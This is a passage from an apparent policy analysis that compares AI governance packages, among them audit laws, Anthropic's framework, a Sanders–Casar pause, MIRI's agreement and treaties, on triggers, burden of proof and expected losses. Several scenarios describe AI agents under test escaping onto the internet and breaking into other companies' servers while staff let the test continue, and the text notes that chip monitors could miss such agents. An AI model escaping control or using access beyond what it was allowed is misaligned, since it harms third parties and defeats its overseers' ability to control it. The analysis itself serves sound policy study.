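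Part of the explanation is economic. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on joint emergency planning and prevent $50 million in expected damage. If only $2 million of that damage would fall on the company, it won't spend the money. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they don't know how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate.

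Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent technical panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and each organisation would file an "if-then" plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios needed changing. An organisation could also put up a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it did nothing.

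In a scenario where agents under test break into another company, OpenAI might rely on Modal, the cloud company whose customer's application the agents took over, to suspend the account. Modal might plan to wait for a request from OpenAI. Hugging Face might plan to cancel exposed credentials without knowing whom to ask for the list. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so someone would have to read all three to see the problem.

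The registry has weaknesses, several of which Mengesha admits. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, companies could file plans they can't carry out, and everyone could feel safer than they should. Detailed plans would also be useful to attackers, so only some organisations could see them. But a basic version needs only a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so it would be cheap compared with almost anything else in this field.

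Other fields also have shared rules for reporting emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The IAEA rates nuclear events on a scale from 0 to 7, so officials in different countries know roughly how bad a "5" is. A similar scale for AI would make the new incident channel between the United States and China more useful. The AI scale would be harder to design, because an AI incident can start as a hacking problem and turn into a biological one.

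### The same words with different meanings

Countries can use the same terms but want different things. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 documents on AI published between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the UN, the OECD and other international bodies. A legal researcher read six of them closely and labelled the ideas in each. Software then grouped the sentences of all 13 into topics, and a team from law, computer science and social science sorted the results into ten themes.

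The EU documents contained 100 topics and the others 58. The two sets shared 26 topics, about a fifth of the 132 distinct ones. The researchers also found that institutions use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric", but attach different values to them. They found that "accountability" had become less prominent in later EU texts, which deal more with compliance and enforcement. The researchers recommend shared vocabularies and technical standards, and stronger international oversight of large technology companies.

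Eight of the study's 13 documents come from the EU, and a count of topics can't show whether a rule works. The study is still a useful warning for treaty drafters, because two countries could both promise "human oversight" of AI and mean different things. One might mean that a citizen can appeal against the system's decisions and the other that an engineer can switch it off, and only the off switch would have helped in July.

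In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) are less ambitious about common rules. They define regulatory interoperability as deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules, which need not be identical. They reviewed existing AI rules and looked for lessons in four older cases: nanomaterials, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. They recommend adaptable rules, early agreement on definitions and measurements, ways to verify compliance, and closer collaboration between engineers and regulators.

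The EU's experience with nanomaterials shows why regulators should consider measurement early when they define what a rule covers. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition under which a material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, are between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Laboratories had no reliable way to count such small particles in many ordinary products, so the EU had to fund a research project, NanoDefine, to find methods. A law on superintelligence could easily repeat this mistake on a much larger scale if it relies on a property that no one can reliably measure.

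For incident reporting, common definitions would save more work than common deadlines. A company that always reports within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's longer one. But if the two states define an incident differently, the company may need two investigations as well as two forms.

Google's charitable arm paid for the interoperability project, and large companies that operate across borders have the most to gain from it. The researchers declare no conflict of interest, and confusing rules also burden small companies. The greater danger is that countries accept each other's approvals without checking them. A developer could then get approval from the most lenient regulator and sell its model in all of those countries.

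### Who holds the knowledge

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, so Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence. Removing the four would make the panel look more independent, but companies would still control most of the evidence, since they have the models and logs and employ most of the people who understand them.

Company researchers could answer an expert body's questions without voting on its conclusions. The EU comes close to this by requiring members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. That rule excludes many of the people with the most recent experience, so the EU has to rely more on its power to get information. The panel can ask the Commission to demand records from a developer. The UN panel has no such power, so what it learns about an incident will depend largely on what the developer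 chooses to publish.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance or deepfakes often complain that extreme risks get too much attention. They argue that the victims of present harms are real and easy to find, while warnings about superintelligence let companies talk about the future instead of fixing their products. Researchers who focus on extreme risks reply that efforts to prevent extinction can't wait until there are victims.

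The UN panel calls part of this problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. This supports taking precautions now that impose little burden, such as logs and incident reports. It supports a ban less clearly, because a ban imposes a large burden even if the danger turns out to be small.

The panel's two co-chairs have different backgrounds. Bengio warns that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, warned in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that AI's benefits will not come from the same forces that are pushing its development. The panel's first report covers sexual deepfakes and mental health as well as loss of control. The members reached only a "broad consensus", so none of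 them had to endorse every point.

Some rules would serve both groups. An auditor with access to a company's records can look for discrimination as well as dangerous behaviour, and a confidential reporting channel can take both kinds of complaint. Other decisions require choosing between them. A threshold of 10^26 operations won't cover a small hiring program that rejects older applicants, and a regulator with 50 staff can't investigate everything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that each of the panel's working groups publish its own report and update it six months later. That would let specialists in both kinds of risk work quickly, but they might also stop reading each other's work.

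### Whether AGI belongs in policy at all

Some critics would drop the idea of AGI from policy. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) analyses statements by leading promoters of AGI and describes a pattern called "deep hype". Ordinary hype fails when a product disappoints, but deep hype lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, which nobody can disprove today. Meanwhile, investors keep funding the companies, politicians come to see regulation as obsolete, and the companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

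The argument is right that AGI is vaguely defined. Without an agreed definition, a company can say AGI is near when it wants investment and far away when it wants to avoid regulation, and nobody can show that it is contradicting itself. The argument also explains why a company might want to warn people about its own product, since a machine powerful enough to end the world would seem very valuable.

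The paper explains less about 2026, when much of the talk about AGI has come from people who want stricter rules, including a ban. Its claim that AGI is not technically feasible has also aged badly, because commercial models now match or beat most people at programming and mathematics. And a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it.

The UN panel rarely uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Its report mentions AGI as one of several labels people have given AI over the years, then discusses what current systems can do. This makes the discussion easier to support with evidence, but a body that studies only current systems may respond too late to new ones.

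A drafter could test the criticism by deleting "AGI" and "superintelligence" from a bill and seeing what is left. The FRONTIER Act would lose almost nothing, since it relies on computation, company size and catastrophic risk. The Sanders–Casar pause would also still work, because it has a computation threshold. The permanent ban would prohibit only systems able to disempower or destroy humanity.

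## The proposals compared on the same tests

The result of a comparison depends heavily on the tests chosen. A scorecard from 2023 counted the safety requirements in each proposal, while a more recent paper assessed whether common proposals would remove the incentive to race. Neither accounted for a proposal's downsides if the danger turned out to be small.

### Two earlier comparisons

Just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) gave 17 proposals a tick or a cross on each of 12 criteria. Seven concerned requirements: safety measures (binding or not), registration, outside audits, proof of safety from the developer, a numerical limit on risk, liability, and a limit on computation. Three concerned exemptions for open-source models, language models and military systems. The last two were whether the proposal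 called for an international regulator and whether it avoided calling for AI to replace humanity.

The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" got one tick, because he does not want humanity replaced. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy got five. Only an article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which called for a shutdown, got all 12. The institute gave its own proposal 11.

The people who scored the proposals included their own, which is awkward, but the choice of criteria is a bigger problem. Almost every tick is for a restriction, so the harshest proposal was bound to score highest, and no column covers cost, delay or the chance that governments would agree. Equal scores can also hide large differences. President Biden's executive order and a French plan to revise the EU's AI Act both got six ticks. The French plan required audits and proof of safety but exempted language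 models, so it would have left out nearly every frontier model.

The institute's own proposal has become much stricter in effect as training runs have grown. Developers of models trained with more than 10^27 operations would have to prove formally that the model was controllable and aligned with human values. Until an international agency existed, the UN Security Council would also have to approve each model. If the largest training run passed 10^27 around August 2026, as Epoch AI's projection implies, the biggest new models would now need a proof that nobody knows how to write and approval from a council where five governments have vetoes. That amounts to a ban, although the scorecard has a cross for this proposal under limits on computation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how politics has moved away from strict regulation since 2023.

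Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, looks at incentives instead. The paper, a preliminary one, lists five conditions that together make a coordination failure hard to escape:

- there are many independent actors;
- each can hold back or race, and racing harms the others;
- racing pays better whatever the others do;
- everyone would be better off if all of them held back;
- agreements are hard to enforce.

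When the third and fourth conditions hold, the only stable outcome of a single round is that everybody races. Software has checked the proof, but it can't check whether AI development meets the conditions, and Dasdan acknowledges that the argument for that part is informal. AI development may not meet them, because a higher risk of catastrophe can turn the race into a problem of trust, as in the earlier example of two countries. Dasdan cites a RAND model in which the race is likewise a prisoner's dilemma for only some payoffs.

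Dasdan then names the obstacle that each standard solution leaves. Voluntary restraint doesn't remove the incentive to race. National laws don't bind foreign rivals, and treaties still have to be enforced. Limits on chips weaken as algorithms improve. Successful safety research would make the race less dangerous but would not remove the reward for coming first. A single worldwide project would have no rivals but would concentrate power.

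This is a better guide than the number of tests a proposal passes, because it explains why a proposal might fail after governments adopt it. Its design also almost guarantees pessimistic results, since a proposal that only makes a catastrophe less likely still counts as leaving an obstacle. To its credit, Dasdan's paper lists what would count against its argument, including a verifiable voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers, or a global limit on computation that governments enforce without cheating. Anthropic's six-week delay falls far short of both.

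### Six packages on eight tests

The table below assumes that governments adopt each package as its sponsors describe it, so the ratings don't reflect how likely adoption is. "Audits with a floor" combines Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act with the federal floor that the Senate letter requests. The July bill, by contrast, would displace some state rules. The Anthropic column uses the June framework rather than the weaker October draft. The conditional treaty is Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, which pauses only models that evaluators find too risky.

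The last two rows are judgements about what people would regret under each package. If the danger proves small, they would regret the money and benefits they gave up for nothing. If it proves large, they would regret the harm the package would probably fail to prevent.

| Test | Audits with a floor | Anthropic's framework | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI agreement | Conditional treaty | White House accord |
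|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, then company size | 10^25 operations and company size | 10^25 for the pause, a verbal definition for the ban | 10^22 for approval, 10^24 for the ban | A number the institutes choose | A company's signature |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | An agency or a court | A new department | A council led by the US and China | National safety institutes | The company |
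| Burden of proof | Government | Split | Developer | Developer | Unclear | Nobody |
| Internal use | Good | Weak | Good | Good for new models | Fair | Promised only |
| Reach abroad | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong among members | Fair among members | None |
| Time to start | Up to two years | One to two years | At once | Years | Years | Already begun |
| Loss if the danger is small | Low | Low | High | Very high | Moderate | Very low |
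| Loss if the danger is large | High | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Very high |

**Trigger.** Anthropic's lower threshold covers more models than the audit package does, but its size test exempts some of their developers. The verbal definition in the Sanders–Casar ban is the only trigger here that could cover a dangerous model regardless of its training cost, but it is also the hardest to apply. MIRI deliberately set its thresholds low. The institutes in the conditional treaty could change their thresholds fastest. The accord covers only six named companies, so it doesn't apply to any other developer, however capable its models are.

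**Who decides.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would act largely on what licensed evaluators tell it, which Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts as a strength. Anthropic's proposal lets legislators choose whether an agency or a court decides. A new department would not share Commerce's duty to promote American business, but it would have to hire nearly all its staff. Either founder of the council MIRI proposes might be able to block a decision. Under the conditional treaty, each institute would pass or fail its own country's models. Companies still set their own standards under the accord.

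**Burden of proof.** The FRONTIER Act places the burden of proof on the government, even in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order to suspend a model expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Anthropic would split the burden, requiring the developer to show that a proper evaluation took place and the agency to show that the model is dangerous. Sanders and Casar would make developers wait for approval. MIRI would do the same for mid-sized training runs, but would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations regardless of the evidence. The conditional treaty can be read as placing the burden on either side, and the accord requires no proof from anyone.

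**Internal use.** Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and large developers must report catastrophic risks even from models they never release. The act rates "good" on this test, but only for imminent dangers. Anthropic's June framework is about deployed models, and Amodei's November principles would close the gap on internal use. The Sanders–Casar pause and the MIRI agreement would stop training itself, before anyone can use a new model, but the MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models. The treaty's evaluators see a model only at agreed points in its training. The accord promises internal monitoring, but no outsider can compel it.

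**Reach abroad.** The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a foreign company that sells to Americans. But a fine deters only a company with something to lose in the United States, and the other two American packages have the same limit. Sanders and Casar would add a duty to seek agreements abroad. Members of the MIRI agreement would count one another's chips. The conditional treaty also tracks chips but sets no penalty for a government that refuses to pause a model. The accord doesn't bind foreign developers at all.

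**Time to start.** The accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. Audits could take two years to produce a report, although a federal floor would keep California's and New York's rules in force meanwhile. Anthropic's framework also needs an agency and qualified evaluators, which would take perhaps one to two years. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin at once, but ending it could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and issued its central mortgage rule 18 months later. At the same pace, the pause would last two and a half years. Both treaties need negotiation, ratification and inspectors.

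**Loss if the danger is small.** A few rich companies would spend some money and time on audits. The loss would be slightly larger under Anthropic's framework, because an agency could hold back a harmless model. Under the conditional treaty, a false alarm could stop work in several countries. The loss would be far larger under the two packages that halt development. The earlier assumption that each year of delay leads to 6 million deaths is probably too high, but on that assumption a pause of two and a half years would lead to 15 million deaths and a 20-year halt to 120 million.

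**Loss if the danger is large.** Nobody could force a signatory of the accord to stop. The audit package and Anthropic's framework both let a developer build a dangerous model and rely on an evaluator to recognise it in time. The Sanders–Casar bill stops American developers quickly but not foreign ones. The conditional treaty can reach developers in every member country, provided the tests work. MIRI's agreement depends least on anyone recognising a dangerous model, so it has the lowest loss rating, though secret projects and forbidden research would remain risks.

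### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a company with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, using efficient new methods. The model can help a biologist design a pathogen.

Under the audit package, the company isn't a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to produce a framework or a report. The Secretary couldn't suspend its model even by emergency order, because those orders apply only to frontier models and officials couldn't lower the threshold to include this one. The federal rules are only a floor, which would help a little, since a state could write its own rule for small but dangerous models. Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover the company either, because it falls below the thresholds for both computation and company size.

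The Sanders–Casar pause doesn't cover it either. The bill's list of precursor characteristics would cover it only if the list is a prohibition rather than a set of warning signs.

MIRI's agreement would have stopped the training run, along with every harmless run of the same size. Whether the conditional treaty would have covered the run depends on the threshold the institutes choose. The accord would apply only if one of its six signatories had trained the model. The EU's power to designate a model below its own threshold would deal with this case better than any of the American packages, and Congress could create the same power with one paragraph of legislation.

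### An unreleased model that gets out

In the next case, one of the largest developers is training a research model with more than 10^26 operations. Its agents find a way onto the internet in the first week and break into another company's servers six weeks later.

The audit package does well at first, because near-miss reporting would alert officials to the first week's discovery while there was still time to act. Commerce could then issue an emergency order if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for defying it. But it would be hard to argue at a hearing that agents pose such a risk when they have reached the internet and harmed nobody. The outcome would probably depend on the new corrective orders, and the November summary doesn't specify whether they could halt a training run.

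Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so the report would still be due a month before the break-in. The agency could threaten to block the company's next release, but it could not switch off the research model.

The Sanders–Casar pause and the MIRI agreement would both have made this training run illegal. Neither would prevent a model that a company had finished before the rules began from escaping. MIRI's inspectors would watch the chips, so they might notice odd activity, though monitors that check for forbidden training could easily miss agents doing ordinary computing. The conditional treaty's evaluators might not visit during those six weeks.

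OpenAI already had much of what the accord promises, yet its staff let the test continue after the June alert. Another internal team might have been more cautious, but it would still have worked for the company that wanted the test finished.

### A developer in a country that stayed out

Suppose a laboratory abroad trains a model with 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. The laboratory has no office, customers or bank account in the United States.

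All three American packages fail, and failure would have the worst consequences under the Sanders–Casar bill because American developers would not be advancing. How much that matters depends on how quickly the laboratory could catch up. Earlier estimates for China were six months to a year.

A treaty's members could refuse to sell chips to a country outside it. That would work fairly well against a training run of 10^26 operations, but badly against one just above MIRI's limit of 10^24, because a smuggler could gather enough chips for it. If sanctions also failed, members would have to choose between accepting the model and using sabotage or force. A very low limit therefore gives more protection against training runs by members, but is harder to enforce on other countries.

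The conditional treaty has a smaller version of this problem but fewer tools to address it, since it relies mainly on trade and shared benefits to attract members. It might still attract more members, because joining would not mean giving up frontier development. Neither treaty would achieve much if China or the United States stayed out.

### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would instead put much of the effort into serious reform of institutions and into resilience, which they regard as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call advanced AI transformative and expect broad benefits from it, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will. They are starting a research organisation called STABL to pursue this programme.

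Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) describes Narayanan and Kapoor's example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to redesign the trials. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything and were still "normal" in the sense they meant.

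Resilience does surprisingly well in the three cases above. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model designed them and however little computation it used. A company that replaces exposed passwords quickly is harder for anyone's agents to break into. The same defences apply to foreign and domestic models. None of the six packages works in all three cases.

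Speed is a problem for the programme. Bottlenecks slow down good uses of AI, such as new drugs, which need approval from regulators and hospitals, but attackers can act without approval, as OpenAI's agents did. Many thousands of organisations would also have to put defences in place, including some like the two that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems. And if a superintelligence could get around most human defences, resilience would gain little time. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that they want a broad portfolio that includes alignment, so the failure of one defence need not be fatal.

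Neely raises a different worry, that people who redesign institutions in a hurry may remove controls they later wish they had kept. For example, a faster clinical trial is an improvement only if it still catches bad drugs.

### Disputes about facts and about values

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* calls the main factual uncertainties "strategic parameters" and sorts them into technical questions (such as how fast AI will improve), questions about who will build it, and questions about which rules could work. Supporters of the six packages disagree on many points because they answer these questions differently.

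Speed is the clearest example. Dasdan cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about half a percent over ten years. In October 2026 he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them in production. A forecaster can therefore misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how fast businesses adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues' proposal relies on slow adoption, while supporters of a pause worry about what a model could do before anybody adopts it.

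People who agree on all of this could still choose different packages. The invented numbers below put the last two rows of the main table on one scale, where a higher number means a bigger loss.

| Package | Loss if the danger is small | Loss if the danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 0 | 100 |
| Audits with a floor | 2 | 80 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 20 | 40 |
| MIRI agreement | 60 | 15 |

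Let p be the chance that the danger is large. Audits have a smaller expected loss than the accord when

2(1 − p) + 80p < 100p

which is true once p passes about 9%. The Sanders–Casar bill overtakes audits at about 31%, and the MIRI agreement overtakes the bill at about 62%. An argument about whether p is 5% or 40% is an argument about facts, and better evidence could settle some of it.

Someone who counts the generations that would never be born, as well as people alive today, might multiply the right-hand column by ten. The switching points would then fall to about 1%, 4% and 14%. At p = 20%, this person would favor the MIRI agreement, while someone who counts only people alive today would favor audits. An experiment can't settle their disagreement, because it is about whose lives to count.

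Other disputes about values are easier to miss. The argument over the burden of proof is mostly about who should lose when the evidence is unclear, the company that has to wait or the stranger whose server its agents enter. People also differ on how much power they would give one government, or two, for a given amount of safety. Dasdan's fourth condition mixes questions of fact and values, because whether everyone would be better off holding back depends both on the risk and on how much each country cares about winning.

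People who disagree about facts can at least make conditional deals. A supporter of audits and a supporter of a pause might agree on which test result would justify stopping, as long as they wrote the agreement down before either knew the result.

### What fits together

Audits are compatible with most of the other packages. The accord could cover the months before audits begin. The auditors its companies hire by 31 December could gain practice, although some would fail a proper test of independence. The conditional treaty needs accredited private firms to check developers' security, and licensed American verifiers could do that work. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and a chip registry would help every package, and both treaties need the registry anyway.

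Resilience is compatible with all six, and is worth funding even if the danger proves small, since better passwords also stop ordinary criminals. It would clash in one respect with a long halt, because defenders want newer models so they can find flaws before attackers do.

Dasdan suggests combining a consortium of the leading AI powers, hardware tracking, safety research and a "windfall clause", under which developers promise in advance to share any profits above 1% of world GDP. That threshold is over $1 trillion a year, so signing would cost a company nothing until it had more or less won the race. The clause would make losing less frightening for companies, but it would do little for military leaders, who are not competing for profit.

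The MIRI agreement forbids training above 10^24 operations, while the conditional treaty allows it if the model passes its tests. A country that joined both would have to obey the MIRI ban, so there would be no large models left to test under the treaty. Governments could instead start with the conditional treaty and move to a halt if its evaluators kept failing models or couldn't tell which ones were safe, keeping the same inspectors and chip records.

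The Sanders–Casar pause is also incompatible in practice with the accord, which assumes that companies keep building. The pause can follow an audit law more easily than it can run alongside one. Auditors could give Congress evidence for a pause, and the new department would need their skills once it was running.

Some of the proposals conflict in their details. A federal floor and a federal override can't both apply to the same state rule. The FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's October draft makes a court petition the only way. If Congress passed both, a developer facing an emergency order could argue that Anthropic's provision forbade it. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would also stop a new Department of Artificial Intelligence from acting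 in the emergencies Sanders and Casar want it to handle, unless their bill repealed the clause.
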